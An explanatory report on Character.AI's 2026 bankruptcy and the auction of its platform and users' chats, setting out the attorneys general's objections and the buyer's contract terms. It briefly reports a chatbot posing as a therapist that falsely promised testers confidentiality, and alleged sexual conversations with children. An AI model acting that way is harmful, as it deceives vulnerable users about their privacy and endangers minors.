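# The conditions 42 attorneys general sought on the sale of Character.AI users' chats

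## The bankruptcy, the stored chats and the rules of the sale

Character.AI is an online service where people create chatbot characters and publish them for other users to talk to. The company behind it, Character Technologies, Inc., filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026 and offered nearly everything it owned for sale, including users' stored chats with the characters. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to reject the terms of the sale or, at the least, to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from it. As of December 6, 2026, the court had not ruled, and a hearing was due to begin the next day.

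### Why the company failed

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021, and by 2023 investors valued it at $1 billion. Its chatbots cost far more to run than they earned. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media, gives the figures that the chief executive, Colin Adams, provided to the court. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing power for its AI models, down from $13.8 million a month the year before. Its total revenue, including advertising, peaked at $5.3 million a month. Cheaper hardware, job cuts and a switch to openly released models from other developers reduced the losses, but in August 2026 the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each in its court papers, according to Tech Times UK's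 *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026).

The company also faced lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Kentucky sued in January 2026, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a character that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. By then the company had stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, a change it announced in October 2025 and scheduled for late November. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office objected in its complaint that the ban was incomplete because minors could still use other features, including Stories, in which a user sets up a scene between chatbots.

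Legal exposure drove buyers away as well. In August 2025 the company hired an investment bank to look for a buyer or new financing. The bank approached about 28 parties and received one proposal, which the company judged unworkable. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a court declaration by Adam Dunayer, the company's later banker, who said those approached liked the product and its audience but thought the "litigation and regulatory overhang" too great. Dunayer wanted to persuade the court that a short auction would be enough, so he had a reason to stress how thoroughly the company had already searched.

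The company filed under Chapter 11, the part of the US Bankruptcy Code that lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Lawyers call a company in this position the debtor. The case is number 26-11603, before Judge Brendan L. Shannon. On the day of the filing, the company assured users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the service was still running and that its privacy policy still applied. It also said it would wind the platform down if no bidder made a workable offer to keep it going. The possible outcomes therefore included a sale on the company's terms, a sale on the states' terms and closure.

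### How a Section 363 sale runs

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code governs sales of a bankrupt company's assets outside its ordinary business. The company picks the buyer, but the court must approve the sale.

The process normally begins with an order that sets the rules and dates for bidding. Character Technologies first proposed a schedule of about six weeks, with an auction on November 23 and a hearing the next day. The states objected to the proposed rules. At a hearing on October 30, Judge Shannon indicated he would overrule the objections, and on November 4 the court entered an order with slightly later dates.

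Next the debtor names a stalking horse bidder, whose signed offer sets the floor for the auction. This bidder spends money examining the assets and may still lose them to a rival, so the contract often promises it a breakup fee if that happens. Other bidders must submit their offers by a deadline. If any of those offers qualify, the debtor holds an auction and announces a winner.

The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) gave November 18 as the last day for general objections to the sale, six days before bids were due and almost two weeks before the auction. After that date, objectors could challenge only the conduct of the auction, changes to a stalking horse's contract and, if the winner was not a stalking horse, the winning bidder or its ability to perform. The stalking horse for the platform won, so changes to its contract are the main new matter an objector can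 raise at the hearing, alongside any objections already on file.

At the sale hearing, the judge listens to the debtor and the objectors. If he approves the sale, he signs a sale order, which can attach duties to the sale. The order usually lets the buyer take the assets "free and clear", meaning without the seller's old debts and many of the claims against the seller. Character Technologies asked for a sale free and clear to the fullest extent that section 363 allows. The sale closes when the parties have met the remaining conditions and exchange the money for the assets.

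On November 5 the company filed the standard contract that it wanted a buyer of the platform to sign. The contract ran to 48 pages and left the price and the list of assets blank. It included none of the nine conditions that the states had set in October for any buyer, as Rijo (2026) observed in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The sale order therefore mattered more than usual to the states, because it was the obvious other place to protect users.

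### Disney's license and everything else

The company ran two simultaneous sales because its best-known bidder did not want the app. Disney Worldwide Services, Inc., an affiliate of The Walt Disney Company, agreed to pay $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive license to certain intellectual property, together with certain legal claims that the company holds. Because the license is non-exclusive, the company can still sell the same technology to another buyer.

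In September 2025, Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters without permission. A year later, Disney was negotiating for the company's technology and hiring the people who had built it. It paid $7.5 million of the price before the bankruptcy began. EconoTimes' *Disney's Bid Includes Job Offers for at Least 60 Character.AI Workers* (2026) reports that Disney offered jobs to at least 60 of the company's workers and made no commitment to keep the chatbot running. Those who moved included the former chief executive, Karandeep Singh Anand. Under a separate services agreement, Disney lends some of these staff back to Character.AI for the transition.

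The second track covered everything else: the brand, the website and mobile apps, the AI models, and the user accounts with their chats. On November 14 the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the stalking horse bidder for these assets, at $10 million. In *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, Hong (2026) found from Delaware's corporate register that the bidder had existed for one day. Disney had promised nothing about the app, so the app's survival and the fate of the chats both depended on this second sale. The states filed a separate objection to Disney's license on November 11.

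The auction produced a much higher price for the platform. On December 2 the company reported, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", which doesn't specify how much is cash. Disney won its license at the original $20 million. Immersive Holdings LLC is the backup bidder for the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through.

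### What the chats contain and how many accounts there are

Users often talk with the same character for weeks or months, and the company keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). These chats reveal more than a list of customers and their purchases would. Some users treated the characters as friends, and others as therapists or physicians. Users wrote to the characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, according to the states' statements to the court and Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026). The attorneys general also describe chats in which characters drew children and adults into explicit sexual conversations. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) points out that these are the attorneys general's descriptions and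 that no court has made findings on them.

The company links each chat to the user's profile and stores metadata about the conversation and the device, including IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) and possibly other information about location. A chat can therefore lead back to a person even if the user never gives a name in it. The company also assigned risk scores to users it had flagged. A buyer would receive these scores, which are judgements already made about individuals who may never have seen them.

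The California Attorney General's announcement of the coalition's opposition, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), puts the archive at more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Both figures come from Kentucky's January 2026 complaint, which cites company records, so they probably describe the service nine months or more before the bankruptcy.

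The smaller figure, 2.1 million, counts accounts "declared under 18", in the wording reported in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026). A thirteen-year-old who entered an adult's date of birth is counted as an adult, a problem the states raised in October. Some adults may have declared themselves younger than they were, but children had far more reason to misstate their age, so minors probably opened more than 2.1 million accounts. The company said on December 2 that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer, but how many accounts that excludes depends on how the company decides who is under 18.

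Neither figure is a count of current users, because an account can go unused for years with its chats intact and one person can open several. When Kentucky sued, the service had more than 20 million monthly users, according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*. That number is close to 21 million, but it measures activity and apparently isn't limited to the United States. The number of accounts matters more for the sale, because a person who left the service in 2024 without deleting their account may still have chats in the archive.

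### Who wants what

The debtor wants a high price and a quick closing because it loses money every month the platform runs. Its creditors also want a high price. The company told the court that its list of creditors and others entitled to notice had more than 200 parties. In mid-October, no official committee represented the creditors without collateral. Bidders want wide freedom to use what they buy and as little of the seller's legal trouble as possible. A strict privacy condition could lower what they will pay, and the failed search for a buyer in 2025 suggests that this concern is real.

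Pennsylvania and Kentucky have interests on both sides of that trade-off. Like the other states, they enforce consumer protection and privacy law, and they joined the opposition seeking conditions on the buyer. They are also on the company's list of its 20 largest unsecured creditors because of their lawsuits, so a higher price could mean more money for them.

Users take no part in the auction, and they want different things. Many would like to keep their characters and chat histories. The company appeals to this interest when it defends the deal, describing the transfer of user information as the way to let people continue "without interruption" and denying that it is selling data to a data buyer. Other users never expected a stranger to hold what they had written. For them, it might be better if the platform closed and deleted its archive, although closure alone would not guarantee deletion.

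Two other participants have no financial stake in the outcome. The US Trustee, part of the Justice Department, monitors whether the parties follow bankruptcy rules. At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises it on how a sale would affect customers' privacy. Both objected to choosing Smirks and Pangs as stalking horse while its financial backer was secret. They withdrew those objections, Giella reported, once the company identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

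### Timeline

- October 12, 2026: Character Technologies files for Chapter 11.
- October 13: The company asks the court to approve bidding rules, with Disney as stalking horse for the license.
- October 14: Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia file their notice with nine conditions for any buyer.
- November 4: The court enters the order on bidding.
- November 11: The states object to Disney's license.
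- November 14: The company selects Smirks and Pangs as stalking horse for the platform.
- November 18: General objections to the sale fall due.
- November 24: Bids fall due. California's attorney general announces the objection by 42 attorneys general to the sale of the platform and chats.
- December 1: Scheduled date of the auction.
- December 2: The company announces the winning bids.
- December 7 and 8: Sale hearing, originally set for December 3 and 4.
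- About December 31: Planned closing of both sales, two weeks after the December 17 limit in Disney's October agreement.

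## What the attorneys general asked the court to require

In October, before anyone had bid for the platform, the attorneys general told the court and potential buyers most of what they would require of a sale. They then lost a dispute over the auction rules, which had little to do with users' data. In November, after a bidder had signed a contract, they asked the judge to reject the deal.

### The October notice

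On October 14, two days after the company filed for bankruptcy, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a 28-page "notice of interest and reservation of rights". Signers use this type of filing to warn the other parties about a problem and preserve their own right to object later, without asking the judge for a ruling. The states said they were acting "out of an abundance of caution", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They gave four reasons for acting so early: the sensitivity of the chats, the number of minors using the service, the risks of particular features and the speed of bankruptcy cases.

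The attorneys general attached three earlier legal actions as exhibits, which brought the filing to more than 300 pages. Rijo identifies them as Kentucky's complaint, a petition by Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine and a 2024 lawsuit in Texas against the company, its founders and Google.

The notice set nine conditions for a sale of the app or its user data. Rijo singles out four of them in summary:

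- The service must have effective age checks.
- The service must remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers.
- Nobody may train AI models on the content of chats beyond what users consented to.
- A user's advertising opt-out must cover the whole account, so that the user doesn't have to repeat it on every device.

Age checks and the removal of characters falsely presented as professionals would change how the app runs. The rules on training and advertising would limit how an owner could use the data.

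The states also gave evidence that users had reason to expect confidentiality. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes an example from the notice. When two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested a chatbot that posed as a therapist, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A user who believed this would not have expected a later owner of the company to have a record of the conversation.

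Other accounts describe the October demands less precisely. *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) reports the states' concern that a buyer could acquire voice recordings as well as written conversations. Radar Digital's *Character.AI* (2026) describes a demand to delete data and limit the commercial use of chat histories before any transfer. These details could be further conditions from the list of nine or a journalist's paraphrase of it, so they are weaker evidence of what the states asked for than the four conditions above.

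The states reserved the right to object to the sale, the bidding rules and any later bankruptcy plan, and to request a consumer privacy ombudsman. The court later ordered the appointment of one. The nine conditions were not binding, and the company left all of them out of the standard contract it offered bidders on November 5.

### The dispute over the auction rules

The states' next filing, on October 23, was about Disney's license. In it, 31 states and the District of Columbia objected to the bidding rules the company had proposed. *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (Rijo, 2026) explains that their main complaint was that the rules would exclude offers worth more than Disney's.

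A rival had to bid at least $21.7 million for the license. The company would keep $5.5 million that Disney had already paid no matter who won, but it would owe Disney a $700,000 breakup fee if a rival won. A rival bid of $15.2 million would leave the company with $20 million ($15.2 million plus $5.5 million, minus $0.7 million), the same as Disney's price. The states argued that the rules excluded every bid between $15.2 million and $21.7 million, even though each would have left the company better off than Disney's offer.

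The attorneys general asked the court to cut Disney's fee and give rival bidders more time and better access to information. They also asked it not to use the bidding order to approve legal releases (promises not to sue) that the company had given Disney and its own former chief executive before the bankruptcy. They did not ask the judge to undo those earlier decisions. The coalition also joined a separate objection by the US Trustee.

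At a hearing on October 30, Judge Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections and approve the rules with some revisions. Rijo (2026) compared the company's revised order with the earlier draft in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*. Disney kept its fee and the $21.7 million minimum for rival bids. The auction moved from November 23 to December 1, giving other bidders about another week. The company also deleted a clause that would have counted creditors who stayed silent as agreeing to the sale. The deletion matters in practice because consent is one of the grounds on which section 363 allows a sale free and clear of someone's interest in the assets.

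Disney and most of the objectors accepted the wording of the revised order, but Florida continued to object. The court entered the order on November 4. The version the company had submitted the day before overruled the remaining objections to the bidding process "on the merits with prejudice", which means the states cannot raise them again.

The order covered the bidding process and did not decide what a buyer would owe users. The states had argued about price, timing and releases. They could still object to the sale itself and to its treatment of the chats.

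The order also affected the later dispute over Smirks and Pangs. It let the company name additional stalking horse bidders until November 14, and the company named Smirks and Pangs that day. Rijo notes that a choice would take effect without a hearing unless someone objected by November 18.

### When the states objected in November, and who signed

The states filed their objection to the platform sale on Monday, November 23, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office announced it the next day. Jones mentions a November 20 filing by the states, which may be this objection or a separate one about Disney.

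November 23 was five days after the general deadline for objections. The company may have agreed to give the states more time, as it did for the US Trustee in October. If it didn't, it could argue that the objection came too late.

Forty-two attorneys general signed, representing 41 states and the District of Columbia. Reports of "42 state attorneys general" count the District as a state. Florida, Maryland and Missouri had not signed the October notice but joined in November. Massachusetts had supported the October filing in its Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) but is not on the November list. These changes raised the number of states from 39 to 41.

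Most of the other counts of attorneys general refer to different filings. The "40 attorneys general" in October headlines were the 39 states and the District of Columbia that signed the notice. Thirty-two offices signed the October 23 objection to the bidding rules, and later additions brought that group to 40 states and the District, by Rijo's count. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), from Oregon's Department of Justice, gives "at least 42 states and the District of Columbia" for the objection to Disney's license. That would be at least 43 offices, one more than signed the objection to the platform sale.

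### The three grounds

The states' broadest argument, in a filing quoted by Hong, is that "State law bars the Debtor from selling Character.AI users' personal information". They also cite the promise in the debtor's privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". A cash auction appears to be the kind of sale the policy ruled out, but whether such a promise binds a company in bankruptcy is a separate legal question.

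The attorneys general also argue that chats deserve particular protection if users created them as minors or if they contain sensitive data. The first category depends on the user's age at the time of the chat, so it would include a 19-year-old's chats from age 15. The company's December 2 promise covers the accounts of users under 18, which may be a narrower group.

The states also cite a federal rule that bars companies from sharing personal information about a child under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

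Sensitive data is harder to define. The Illinois Attorney General's examples include chats about suicidal thoughts and sexual conversations with adults as well as children, so this category protects some adults too. But the examples don't settle which other chats are sensitive, and somebody would have to sort the whole archive. A conversation about a breakup, for example, could turn into one about suicide after several weeks.

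Finally, the states argue that the company cannot transfer the app itself without the safeguards required by consumer protection laws and companion-chatbot laws, which regulate chatbots that people use for companionship or emotional support. This argument would still apply if the company deleted every stored chat before the sale, because the new owner would be running the same service. The states say the service appears to violate their laws against unfair and deceptive practices, but no court has ruled on that in this case.

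The attorneys general also objected that the company had given bidders information about its safety failures and possible legal liability that it had not given the court, the states or users. They objected to the bidder's anonymity as well, but the company has since named the bidder.

### The main requests and the minimum

The coalition asked Judge Shannon for three rulings on the deal in front of him:

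- deny the proposed sale terms;
- reject Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder;
- deny its $350,000 breakup fee.

The fee was 3.5% of the original $10 million price, the same percentage as Disney's. The states had already failed to get Disney's fee reduced, so they were unlikely to persuade the judge that this one was too large. They could also oppose it based on their objections to the bidder and its contract.

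The attorneys general also asked that any sale, at a minimum, exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and include conditions that protect users. These terms are a fallback if the judge accepts Smirks and Pangs as the buyer. If he rejects the company, they would also apply to any other buyer, so they would be needed even if the attorneys general won the three rulings.

Some of the requests matter less now that Smirks and Pangs has won the auction. It no longer needs to be the lead bidder, and the breakup fee matters only if the sale fails. The court still has to decide on the demands about the contract terms and the data.

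### Four kinds of condition

The requests would protect users in different ways, and they place the work on different people.

To exclude data from the sale, the company would remove certain chats before closing, so the buyer would never hold them. Users would not have to trust the buyer with those chats, but they would depend on the company to identify the right ones. Excluding chats would not delete them, so the bankrupt company would still have them unless the court ordered otherwise.

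The judge could delay the sale until the company or the buyer had taken particular steps. These could include age checks and the removal of false therapists, which the states seem to want before closing, judging by their argument about transferring the platform. Both measures would have to continue after the sale to be of much use. The delay would add to the company's losses.

The duties that bind the buyer after the sale would govern how it uses the data, for example in training AI models. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed would move chats without users' further consent and end the company's privacy promises at closing. Someone has to enforce the buyer's duties, and those duties also have to bind anyone who later buys the data.

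The attorneys general asked the court to screen buyers. The court can refuse one whose ownership or record makes it unsuitable. This safeguard is weak on its own because, as the Illinois Attorney General warns, an approved buyer could later pass the data to an affiliate or a new owner without notifying users, regulators or the judge.

The table groups the requests by kind and ends with the rulings on the deal itself. Some requests marked "November" may have had counterparts among the other October conditions. "Implied" means that the states criticised the contract for lacking a protection, but the Illinois announcement does not list that protection as a separate request.

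| Kind | Request | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding data | Leave children's chats out of the sale | November |
| Excluding data | Leave other sensitive data out of the sale | November |
| Before transfer | Introduce effective age checks | October; November only through the general demand for legal safeguards |
| Before transfer | Remove characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers | October; November only through the general demand for legal safeguards |
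| Before transfer | Meet consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws | Both; October through specific measures |
| Binding the buyer | Train models on chats only as far as users consented | October; implied in November by the complaint about unlimited use |
| Binding the buyer | Apply advertising opt-outs to the whole account | October; November criticises the lack of any duty to honor opt-outs |
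| Binding the buyer | Honor users' deletion requests | Implied in November; Radar Digital reports a deletion demand in October |
| Binding the buyer | Restrict resale and transfers to related companies | Implied in November |
| Binding the buyer | Add conditions that protect users | Both; November in general terms |
| Who may buy | Reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder | November |
| Ruling on the deal | Deny the proposed sale terms | November |
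| Ruling on the deal | Deny the $350,000 breakup fee | November |

The October conditions in the table mostly concern the conduct of whoever runs the service. The clearest new demand in November is to withhold some data from the buyer entirely. By then the states had seen a contract that omitted their conditions, which gave them less reason to rely on a buyer's later conduct.

### Did the states ask the court to block the sale?

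Several headlines suggest that the attorneys general asked the court to block the sale. TechSpot wrote that they "move to block" the sale of user chats. Hong's headline uses "trying to stop it", and the title of Bell (2026), *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*, is similar. Oregon's justice department was inconsistent, with "asks court to block sale" in the web address of its announcement but "challenges" in the headline.

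The states asked the judge to deny the terms of the deal that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, so "block" is accurate for that deal. The word also fairly describes the states' broadest legal argument, which would bar the company from selling personal information on any terms.

The states asked the court to set conditions on what "any sale" of the company must exclude and include, rather than to forbid every sale. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, urged the court "to change the terms of this auction", Giella reports. The states' minimum demand is narrower than the legal argument behind it. It would apparently let a buyer receive adults' less sensitive chats if the court attached suitable protections.

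The word "block" describes the October filing less accurately. Nguyen (2026), in *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers in Character.AI*, called that notice "legal action", although the states did not ask for a ruling in it. Law360's headline, *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*, is closer to what the states wrote.

Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of both the data and the AI models until it knows how the company built the models and whether it had the right to use the underlying data. The Illinois Attorney General's announcement does not include a request for such a pause.

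## The bid by Smirks and Pangs and its terms for user data

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC opened the bidding for the platform at $10 million and later won the auction at a much higher price. The company was ten days old, and its purchase contract one week old, when the attorneys general filed their objection asking the court to reject the contract. That November contract is still the best evidence of the terms the company wanted for users' chats, because no amended version appears to have become public by December 6.

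### A buyer formed for the purchase

Smirks and Pangs was formed on Friday, November 13, according to Delaware's company register. Character Technologies chose it as the stalking horse bidder the next day. Rijo reported in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026) that Character Technologies' notice to the court gave the price, the breakup fee and a list of assets but did not name the buyer's owner.

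Investors often set up a new company for an acquisition, so that any debts and lawsuits that come with the purchase stay separate from their other holdings. The arrangement is lawful, but a one-day-old company has no record of handling personal data for the states to examine. Smirks and Pangs may also own little besides the platform. If so, a state that won a penalty against it for misusing chats could have trouble collecting.

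According to the notice, the buyer had no connection to Character Technologies apart from the contract. A connection would matter because judges examine sales to insiders more closely, and because section 363(m) of the Bankruptcy Code protects a buyer who acted in good faith if someone later appeals the sale. But the states could not check the statement while the owner's name was secret.

The two sides signed the contract on November 16. Colin Adams signed for Character Technologies, and Kai McPheeters signed for the buyer as "Authorized Signatory", a title that doesn't show whether McPheeters owns or runs the business. The contract required a $1 million deposit by November 18 and set a December 31 deadline for closing, according to Rijo. Sellers usually keep such a deposit if the buyer withdraws without a reason the contract allows. The contract also included the $350,000 breakup fee that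 the states opposed.

The company filed the 60-page contract the day it was signed, as part of a 128-page filing. Objections to the choice of bidder were due by 9 p.m. on November 18, so anyone who wanted to challenge the terms had about two days to read them.

### What the opening bid covered

Smirks and Pangs agreed to pay $10 million in cash and take on certain liabilities, including "cure costs", the overdue amounts that must be paid before a bankrupt company can transfer its contracts to a new owner. The November 14 notice listed 55 contracts for transfer. By the end of the auction there were 58, mostly for servers and AI infrastructure, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

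The list of assets included the website and apps, the brand, nine patents, and all of the company's AI models with their weights, which are the numerical values a model learns in training. It also included the accounts through which the company earns money from other firms' advertisements. Users' account information and chats were also on the list, along with advertising and analytics data.

Disney's license covers neither user data nor finished models, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. Of the two buyers, only Smirks and Pangs would therefore receive the chats.

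Rijo reported that the user data also includes records of people's consents, advertising opt-outs and age checks. A new owner would have much of the information it needed to respect a user's earlier choice about advertising, but the contract didn't oblige it to do so.

### The request to keep the backer secret

On November 19 the company asked the court for "authority to maintain the confidentiality" of the buyer's financial sponsor. According to Hong, the company called the information commercially sensitive and said that disclosing it could expose the sponsor's investment strategy, which might weaken the sponsor's ability to compete in the AI industry. The company acknowledged the public's interest in open proceedings and said it had withheld only what it thought necessary to protect the parties from harm.

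The request had a recognised legal basis. Bankruptcy filings are public by default, but section 107(b) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a party ask the court to protect confidential commercial information. Secrecy can also help a bidder before an auction, because a rival who knows which fund is behind an offer can estimate how much higher that fund could bid.

The identity of the owner who would control millions of private conversations was secret, so the states could not investigate its privacy record or ability to pay. They also could not tell which related companies might receive the chats, a serious gap because the contract did not restrict transfers after closing.

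On Tuesday, November 24, Judge Shannon approved the opening bid from Smirks and Pangs, making it the lead bidder. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge required the company to reveal who was behind the bidder as a condition of approval, and that the company agreed. But Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, citing The Wall Street Journal, places the disclosure before the approval.

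The backer was Octave Advisors, an investment firm. Faisal adds that Octave Fund I, a venture fund the firm manages, owns all of Smirks and Pangs.

The approval came one day after the states asked the judge to reject the bidder. It set which offer would open the auction and left the decision on the sale for the December hearing.

Some later coverage missed the disclosure. On December 2, Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) still described the bidder as anonymous, and a day later the summary above Dent's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (2026) called it a "mystery company". Both descriptions were out of date, but the public still does not know who invested in the fund or which managers will run Character.AI. The choice of managers matters more than usual because Disney has offered jobs to many of the people who ran the service before.

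### Privacy statements that expire at closing

The signed contract was 12 pages longer than the standard form the company had offered bidders on November 5. In part of the added text, Character Technologies made statements about privacy consents, age assurance (the methods a service uses to establish its users' ages), minors and its dealings with state attorneys general. Rijo found none of these statements in the earlier form.

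Lawyers call such statements representations. A representation states that something is true, while a covenant is a promise to do or not do something. For example, a seller could represent that it had obtained every consent the law requires, but that would not oblige anyone to ask users for consent in the future.

Character Technologies made these representations to the buyer. In most acquisitions, a buyer asks for them so that it can withdraw or claim compensation if they prove false. They suggest that Smirks and Pangs had thought about defects in the company's privacy practices and wanted some protection for itself.

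They may also explain the states' complaint that bidders had received information about legal exposure that the court had not. Sellers commonly list exceptions to their representations in a confidential schedule, which would be a natural place for this information.

The representations expire when the sale closes. If one of them turns out to be false after that, the buyer cannot claim money from Character Technologies under the contract. Expiry at closing is common in bankruptcy sales, where the seller wants to distribute the proceeds to its creditors without holding money back for later claims.

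The expiry does little direct harm to users, because they were not parties to the contract and probably could not have enforced it. The company's promises to users are in its separate privacy policy. But the expiry weakens the company's financial incentive to check its consent records and age data before the transfer, because it would not have to compensate the buyer after closing for false statements.

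Under the November 5 form, the buyer would also take the assets "as is", with whatever defects they have. Rijo reported that the form excluded objections and investigations by attorneys general from its definition of a "material adverse effect". In contracts, that term means a setback serious enough to matter to the deal, often one that lets the buyer withdraw. If the signed contract has the same exclusion, Smirks and Pangs could not treat the states' opposition alone as such a setback.

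### The court order that the buyer wanted

The contract's other important terms on users set out what the judge's order must contain, or leave out, for the sale to go ahead as agreed.

The order must approve the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". That wording appears broad enough to cover users, the parents of younger users and the company's suppliers. The word "further" implies that the consent users gave when they signed up is enough for a change of owner, which the states dispute.

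The accounts of users who did nothing would move to the new owner, and former users might never learn of the change. A user who objected could try to delete their account before the sale closed, but that would help only if the company also erased their chats.

The order must also find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before closing. Without that finding, people harmed by the chatbots might argue that the new owner inherited the old company's liability by running the same business. With it, a family suing over a conversation from 2025 would have to pursue the bankrupt company or other defendants. The finding would apparently not protect the buyer if, after closing, it misused stored chats or a character harmed someone.

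Finally, the order must not impose obligations that the buyer has not accepted. This term conflicts most directly with the states' requests, because many of those requests would place duties on the buyer.

A contract between two companies cannot limit what a judge may order. But if Judge Shannon added a duty that Smirks and Pangs rejected, the buyer could cite this term as a reason not to close the sale. It could also accept the duty or negotiate a milder one.

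The threat of withdrawal carried more weight in November, when Smirks and Pangs was the only disclosed bidder for the platform and the company had said it would close the service if no workable offer arrived. The auction has since produced a backup bidder, so the platform could stay open even if Smirks and Pangs refused the judge's conditions.

### What "no privacy limits" means

The summary above Hong's article accurately describes the contract as putting "no privacy limits on the buyer". The November terms did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections and did not restrict how it could use or transfer the information after closing. According to Constantin, the states add that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data.

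The phrase does not describe the buyer's whole legal position. Smirks and Pangs would have to obey the laws that apply to any company running such a service, even if a contract left them out. Federal law prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices and restricts the collection of data from children under 13. California's privacy law, among others, gives residents a right to ask a business to delete their personal information.

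The missing terms matter most where general law gives users little protection. Californians could still rely on their state's deletion law after the sale, but users in states without a comparable law depend much more on the operator's promises. The contract does not require the new operator to repeat the old promises.

If the sale order contained a specific duty and the buyer broke it, the states could take the evidence back to the bankruptcy court. If they had only general consumer law to rely on, they would probably need to open an investigation and bring a new case, perhaps after the data had reached another company.

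### The auction result

The winning offer of more than $32 million included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International. That is almost two and a half times the opening bid.

The remainder, more than $7 million, is "other valuable consideration", which the company's announcement does not explain. In the November offer, the buyer's non-cash contribution was to take on liabilities, and at least part of this sum probably consists of liabilities too. Creditors can benefit when a buyer takes over a debt, because fewer claims then compete for the bankrupt company's money. But this does not provide cash to pay the remaining creditors, so the cash figure is a better guide to what the sale will bring in.

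Immersive Holdings LLC, the backup bidder, offered $22.5 million plus non-cash consideration, according to Faisal, whose article appeared on a small technology news site. The company's announcement confirms Immersive's role but does not give its price or its terms for user data. If Faisal's figure is right, replacing the winner with Immersive would reduce the cash by $2.2 million, or about 9%. Having a backup bid this close would make it easier for the judge to insist on conditions that Smirks and Pangs disliked, if Immersive would accept them.

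A long delay could cost more than the difference between the bids. When the company filed for bankruptcy in October, it said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, one month's losses would equal about a third of the cash in the winning bid. The losses may have changed since, particularly with staff moving to Disney, but they help explain why the company has pressed for a quick closing.

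The biggest reported change for users is the exclusion of minors' accounts. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* states that no accounts of users under 18, "or their associated data", will go to Smirks and Pangs "under the terms of the transaction". In late November, the attorneys general still described the sale as including more than 2.1 million minors' accounts.

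The timing suggests that the states' objection influenced the change. The privacy ombudsman may also have contributed, or the buyer may have decided that the legal risk of children's chats outweighed their value. The exclusion may not cover every chat the states wanted to protect.

The announcement implies that the exclusion is part of the deal, but a summary on a company blog is weaker evidence than the contract. Both sides had reserved the right to amend the November contract. An amended text would show whether the exclusion is binding and whether the buyer's other terms on user data have changed. Until one is public, the November contract is the latest public source for any terms the announcement does not address.

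### What the price implies about each account

The opening bid of $10 million works out to about 48 cents for each of the 21 million US accounts, and the winning bid to more than a dollar. The table also shows the amount per account if the company withholds exactly 2.1 million minors' accounts, which leaves 18.9 million. All the results are approximate because the states' counts are minimums.

| Price | Per account, all 21 million | Per account, without 2.1 million minors' accounts |
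|---|---|---|
| $10 million opening cash bid | $0.48 | Not applicable |
| $24.7 million winning cash | $1.18 | $1.31 |
| $32 million winning total | $1.52 | $1.69 |

These figures overstate what the buyer is paying for data, because the same money also buys the app, the brand, the AI models, the patents and the advertising accounts. If the chats and account data made up a quarter of the value of the winning cash bid, for example, the buyer would be paying about 29 cents for the data from each of the 21 million accounts. The company has not published how much of the price is for data.

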